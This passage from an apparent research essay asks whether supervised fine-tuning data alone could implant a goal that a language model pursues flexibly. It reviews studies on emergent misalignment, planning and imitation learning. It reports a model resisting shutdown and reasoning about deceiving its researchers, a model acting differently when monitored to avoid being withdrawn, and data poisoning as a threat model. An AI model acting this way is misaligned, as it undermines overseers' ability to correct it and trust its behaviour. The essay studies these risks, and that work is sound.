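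These contradictions make a single aim across conversations unlikely, but they don't rule out an aim that lasts for one conversation. The insecure-code model's score on a mathematics test had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so some of its confusion may come from general damage to its abilities. Other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without any such drop.

The models' self-reports don't settle whether a goal lies behind their harmful answers. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between the harmful intentions that 15 models selected and the harm in their answers. A general disposition to give villainous answers could produce this correlation without any goal. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), some models described themselves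 as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers.

Evans describes a case that comes closer to pursuing a goal. His colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful medical advice and then told it that they were about to shut it down. It gave them a command that might not have worked, and its written reasoning described a plan to deceive them, though its training data had never mentioned such a plan. It didn't always do this, and nobody tested whether it would try another trick if the first were blocked. A villain in a story would also resist being shut down, so a model playing one could respond this way without pursuing survival.

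Results are mixed for models that act through tools. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a Llama model trained to imitate records of tool use. The model leaked confidential information about 24% of the time in a test that gave it the chance, compared with 4.6% before the training. It never schemed in separate tests for scheming, which suggests that the training made certain harmful acts more likely but did not teach the model a general strategy.

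Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model trained this way can pursue an aim, in *Training Natural Schemers*. They used supervised training to give a model the aim of helping as many people as possible over time. The training data included no examples of the model behaving differently when monitored. They then placed it in jobs where a company rule required it to serve users badly. In one job, it followed the rule in 19.4% of monitored cases and 1.4% of unmonitored ones. In two others, the gaps were 10 percentage points and 1 percentage point. In its written reasoning, the model often weighed the harm to the present user against the risk that the company would withdraw it and leave future users without help.

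This is a new way to pursue a trained aim, but the training had supplied most of the ideas it relied on, including the value of staying in operation and the consequences of oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also worded the requests partly to bring out this kind of reasoning. In the job with the 10-point gap, a comparison model without the trained aim had a gap of 35 points, apparently because it followed the rule for its own sake. The gaps grew to between 43 and 95 points only after reinforcement learning, which rewarded obedience in monitored cases but never rewarded the gap itself.

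Researchers have run the blocked-path test on goals that a model receives in its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to cross a grid to a goal behind a locked door. It fetched the key and reached the goal 99.2% of the time, though useless keys also distracted it. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), tests of whether models will do harm to protect a goal also usually state the goal in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that acquired a goal only from fine-tuning examples finds another route when the usual one is blocked.

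## Could supervised data alone produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal?

Suppose someone slips examples into a chat model's fine-tuning data in which it recommends printers from one company, Acme. The model could learn a habit of praising Acme whenever printers come up. It could also learn the aim of getting Acme's printers sold. With that aim, it might suggest a lease to a user who can't afford to buy one, or write a purchasing program with requirements that only Acme meets, even if no example contained a lease or a program. For supervised data alone to produce this second result, four things have to be true:

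1. Imitation training produces machinery for planning.
2. The machinery accepts a new target.
3. Fine-tuning examples can set a target that stays in place across contexts.
4. The model then finds means to the target that appear nowhere in the data.

The first step has the most support. Leela's T82 uses future moves to choose its present one, the tree-climbing transformer works back from its goal, and base language models choose some words to fit an upcoming rhyme. The main evidence for the second step is that the tree-climbing transformer finds the path to whichever leaf the prompt names, and that the open language models wrote towards a new rhyme when researchers steered them. Jenner doubts that T82 could take on a new goal in this way.

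There is less evidence for the later steps. Emergent misalignment shows that training on narrow examples can change behaviour in many contexts, but it seems to spread a disposition rather than a goal. The model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained to help as many people as possible comes closer to the third step, because its reasoning often referred to that aim in tasks unlike its training. It also gives some support to the fourth step, because it behaved somewhat differently when monitored, although no training example had shown this. The network that memorised a star-shaped graph found the start of routes that were not in its training examples, but its input included the goal each time.

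### Learned optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that ordinary training can unintentionally produce a planner. They call the training process a base optimizer, and they call a trained network that itself searches for good outputs a mesa-optimizer. Training can tune many heuristics in advance, or it can build a network that works out a good action when the situation arises.

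They compare the two with a toy model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, spread over N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that contributes x bits of its own in every situation costs f(x). Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

A planner is worth more when situations are more varied. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that P is 1,000 and that a planner uses 500 of it to supply 20 bits in every kind of situation. With 10 kinds, heuristics alone supply 100 bits for each kind, while a planner plus heuristics supplies 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone supply 10 bits for each, while the combination supplies 5 + 20 = 25.

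This calculation doesn't depend on a reward. Hubinger and colleagues mostly discuss reinforcement learning, but they don't limit the idea to it, and internet text is among the most varied training data available. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a planner is compact. A procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze.

The argument is purely theoretical, and the same paper lists obstacles. Training changes a network in small steps, so it will produce a planner only if a partly built one lowers the loss. On the star graphs, a partly built planner didn't lower the loss, and training went badly. Limited computing time, as in a forward pass, also favours heuristics prepared in advance, though Hubinger and colleagues add that a network has more time to complete its computations if it can store intermediate results.

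### Planning in writing

A language model can store intermediate results by writing them down. If it can write out a goal, list ways to reach it and check them one at a time, it doesn't have to do all the planning in a single forward pass. Small networks trained on written records of searches have learned to search this way.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (supervised fine-tuning), found that a written procedure can carry over to subjects that the training examples don't cover. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B on long written solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. In these solutions, the writer tries something, checks it and backtracks. The table compares this with training on varied mathematics problems whose solutions had the long reasoning removed.

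| Test | Before training | Countdown with reasoning | Mathematics without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.7% | 41.7% | 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 43.8% | 40.3% |

By this measure, training on a game about combining numbers improved the model's mathematics more than training on mathematics did, probably because the model learned to check its work and back out of dead ends. The same examples barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model, whose score in competition mathematics rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. The training may therefore partly bring out a procedure that a strong model already has from pretraining.

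Training on written mathematical reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Their reasoning sometimes justified answering by assuming that the request was for educational purposes. Safety fell much less when the training examples left out the reasoning. The models used a way of reasoning learned from mathematics to pursue an unrelated goal, which is weak evidence for the fourth step. However, that goal came from the user's request and was not implanted.

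Written reasoning therefore makes the first two steps easier. It helps much less with the third, because the network still has to bring the aim into its reasoning in contexts where nobody mentions it.

### Mistakes without consequences

There are several reasons to doubt that supervised data alone could produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal. In language models, Hanna and Ameisen found separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks, mostly reaching only a few words ahead, so a new goal might affect some of them but not others. T82's forgotten puzzles show that learned habits can override a line the network has already worked out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues more generally that, because the same training objective produced both the look-ahead and the habits, it is unclear whether such training can produce a model that reliably follows its own calculations.

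Another reason for doubt is that a network trained by imitation can compound its own mistakes. During training, its mistakes don't affect its next input. But when it later acts for itself, one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the network has no examples to follow and is likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much this can worsen performance.

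Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is also the highest total cost possible, so an imitator that is 99% accurate has no guarantee. For example, an imitator might always get the first step wrong but copy the other 99 perfectly. If it cannot recover from that first mistake, every step costs 1. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.

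*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example closer to language models. A predictor is trained with the correct previous output as its input, but after training it has to use its own previous output instead. With an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 outputs, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

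Their remedy, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, and adds the answers to the training data. The imitator therefore also learns from situations that its own mistakes created. If it errs with probability ε in those situations, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost before the expert could get back on track, the extra cost is at most uTε. For u = 3, that is 3 instead of 100. DAgger is still supervised training, but it needs new answers from the expert as the imitator acts, which a fixed set of poisoned examples can't provide.

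### The reply from theory

In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the growth with the length of the task is not inherent in imitation. They assume that

- the training loss is the same logarithmic loss as for language models;
- some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly;
- the network uses the same parameters at every step;
- the total reward for a whole run stays within a fixed range R, however long the run is.

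For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the shortfall in reward is then at most about

R × log|Π| / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task doesn't appear, whereas the older analysis would multiply this expression by it. The logarithmic loss matters because adding it up over a run gives the probability of the whole run, so training controls how often the imitator strays from the expert's path at all. The older bound describes how much damage a fixed error rate per step could do, while Foster and colleagues' result describes how good the imitator will be given the number of recorded runs.

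If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the range of possible total reward and the shortfall both grow in proportion to the length, not to its square. For experts who choose partly at random, as people do when they write, growth with the square is sometimes unavoidable unless mistakes are easy enough to recover from. Foster and colleagues also tested imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the shortfall stayed about the same or shrank slightly as the runs got longer. In simple text-generation experiments, it was also largely independent of length, though less clearly so.

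The second assumption is the hardest to accept here. A network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to reproduce an expert who searches, and T82 doesn't match the search it copied. The result also compares imitator and expert on the same task. It answers the objection that an imitator must drift away from the expert's behavior, but it doesn't cover situations where the usual route to the goal is blocked. An imitator of Acme's salesman might do as well as he does in ordinary conversations and still fail when the user rules out buying a printer.

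Experiments with robots suggest that this gap is real. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, compared behavioural cloning with a system that also practised. The system learned from the expert's recordings and its own attempts to predict the consequences of actions and judge how expert-like they were, then searched for corrections to its planned movements. It did better than the cloned policy across a dozen simulated handling tasks, and the cloned policy still did worse when given five to ten times as many recordings. But the researchers had built in the search procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that practice alone would have produced one.

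A test with language models supports the same conclusion. *MEM1* (2025) compared two versions of a model, one trained by reinforcement learning on two-question tasks and the other by supervised learning on tasks with one, two or three questions. On four-question tasks, the reinforcement-trained version scored 1.120 and the supervised one 0.626. On six-question tasks, the first rose to 1.630 and the second fell to 0.088.

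### Does supervised training only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of supervised training and reinforcement learning (RL). The study gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or RL, using equal computation. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jack, queen and king were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "north", then tested on answering with "left" and "right". In both tests, the prompt included the new rule.

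| Test with the new rule | Starting point | After RL | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The GeneralPoints figures are shares of games solved, and the V-IRL figures are shares of correct steps. The supervised model's losses are the most striking result in the table. Reinforcement learning produced small gains on the card game, and these depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The score under the new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one.

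Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They trained a Qwen model on Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the model kept writing the old commands and solved no levels. When Lin and colleagues scored those commands as if the prompt had never changed, it solved 93%. The model could still play Sokoban but had learned to ignore the instructions, because they were the same in every training example. When each training example instead used four random words as commands, the model solved 89% of levels with the numbers.

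Written reasoning helped the model solve harder puzzles, but varied instructions didn't. The model had trained on a six-by-six grid with one box. On a ten-by-ten grid with two boxes, it solved 19% of levels after ordinary supervised training, 40% after training with both varied instructions and written reasoning, and 10% after reinforcement learning. The 10% figure probably understates what reinforcement learning can do, because in Sokoban Lin and colleagues rewarded the model for matching an expert's next move rather than for solving the level.

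Ren and colleagues attribute some earlier failures to stopping training too soon. When they trained models on long mathematical reasoning, performance in other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and rose above its starting point. In one comparison with the same number of training updates, a model that saw 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on science questions, while one that saw 20,000 examples once scored 46.8%.

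In the newest challenge, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually gets eight attempted solutions per problem, while supervised training gets one. When they used the same number of solutions for both, about 138,000 including wrong ones, supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Supervised training did better with a mixture of solutions from two models.

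These results show that supervised training can do more than memorise, but they support the fourth step less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues sorted the solutions by method and found that larger datasets included more of the rare methods, which the trained models then used more often and more successfully. The extra data therefore worked partly by showing the models more methods, whereas flexible pursuit of a goal requires using methods that the data left out.

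Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, since both produce the same behavior in training. Similarly, a model trained on examples of praising Acme's printers to people shopping for printers may learn only the habit of praising them, or it may learn the aim of helping Acme. Varied examples, in which the model helps Acme in many ways, would make a mere habit less likely. But they would also show the model more ways to help Acme, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether it found any for itself.

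### Where the reinforcement learning happened

"Supervised data alone" can describe just the training that implants the goal or all of the model's training. The difference matters because reinforcement learning can be used at several stages.

Reinforcement learning can be part of implanting the goal, if someone rewards the model for advancing it. The model can then discover new means by trying them during training. Someone who can alter only the data can't reward the model in this way. In the model with the aim of helping many people, the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour became large only after reinforcement learning.

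Reinforcement learning can also come before the supervised training. Most chat models that are likely targets for tampering have already had some, as GPT-4o had before researchers fine-tuned it on insecure code. In such a model, the ability to plan may come from reinforcement learning, so the implanted examples only have to supply the goal. This makes implanting a goal through data a more plausible threat in practice, but it is little evidence of what imitation can do by itself. The experiments by Chu and colleagues don't settle how the two kinds of training interact in this order, because they ran the supervised training first. They found that reinforcement learning failed without supervised training, since the untuned model's answers were too rambling to score, and that it couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted to one rule.

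The third possibility is easy to miss because the reinforcement learning happens in a different model, the one that writes the examples. All three replies to Chu and colleagues are open to this objection. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Ren and colleagues used reasoning from Qwen3-32B and got similar results with DeepSeek-R1, and both of those models were trained partly by reinforcement learning. The best mixture that Hou and colleagues found took 90% of its solutions from a reinforcement-trained version of the model they were training. With one solution per problem, this source also gave better results outside mathematics than a larger and stronger model did.

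These experiments show that supervised training can transfer reasoning that reinforcement learning helped produce. They don't show that it would work as well on text written by people, who seldom write down their false starts. This distinction matters a great deal for whether supervised data alone could produce flexible pursuit of a goal, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to implant one, since anyone can generate examples with a reinforcement-trained model.

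An experiment could separate the effect of a model's earlier reinforcement learning from the effect of implanting the goal. Researchers would train a base model and a reinforcement-trained version of it on the same human-written examples. They would leave out all examples of one way to reach the goal, then block every other way after training. If only the reinforcement-trained version found the missing way, the difference would be due to its earlier reinforcement learning. If the base model found it too, supervised data would have been enough for all four steps, provided that the base model's pretraining text didn't include much reasoning written by reinforcement-trained models.
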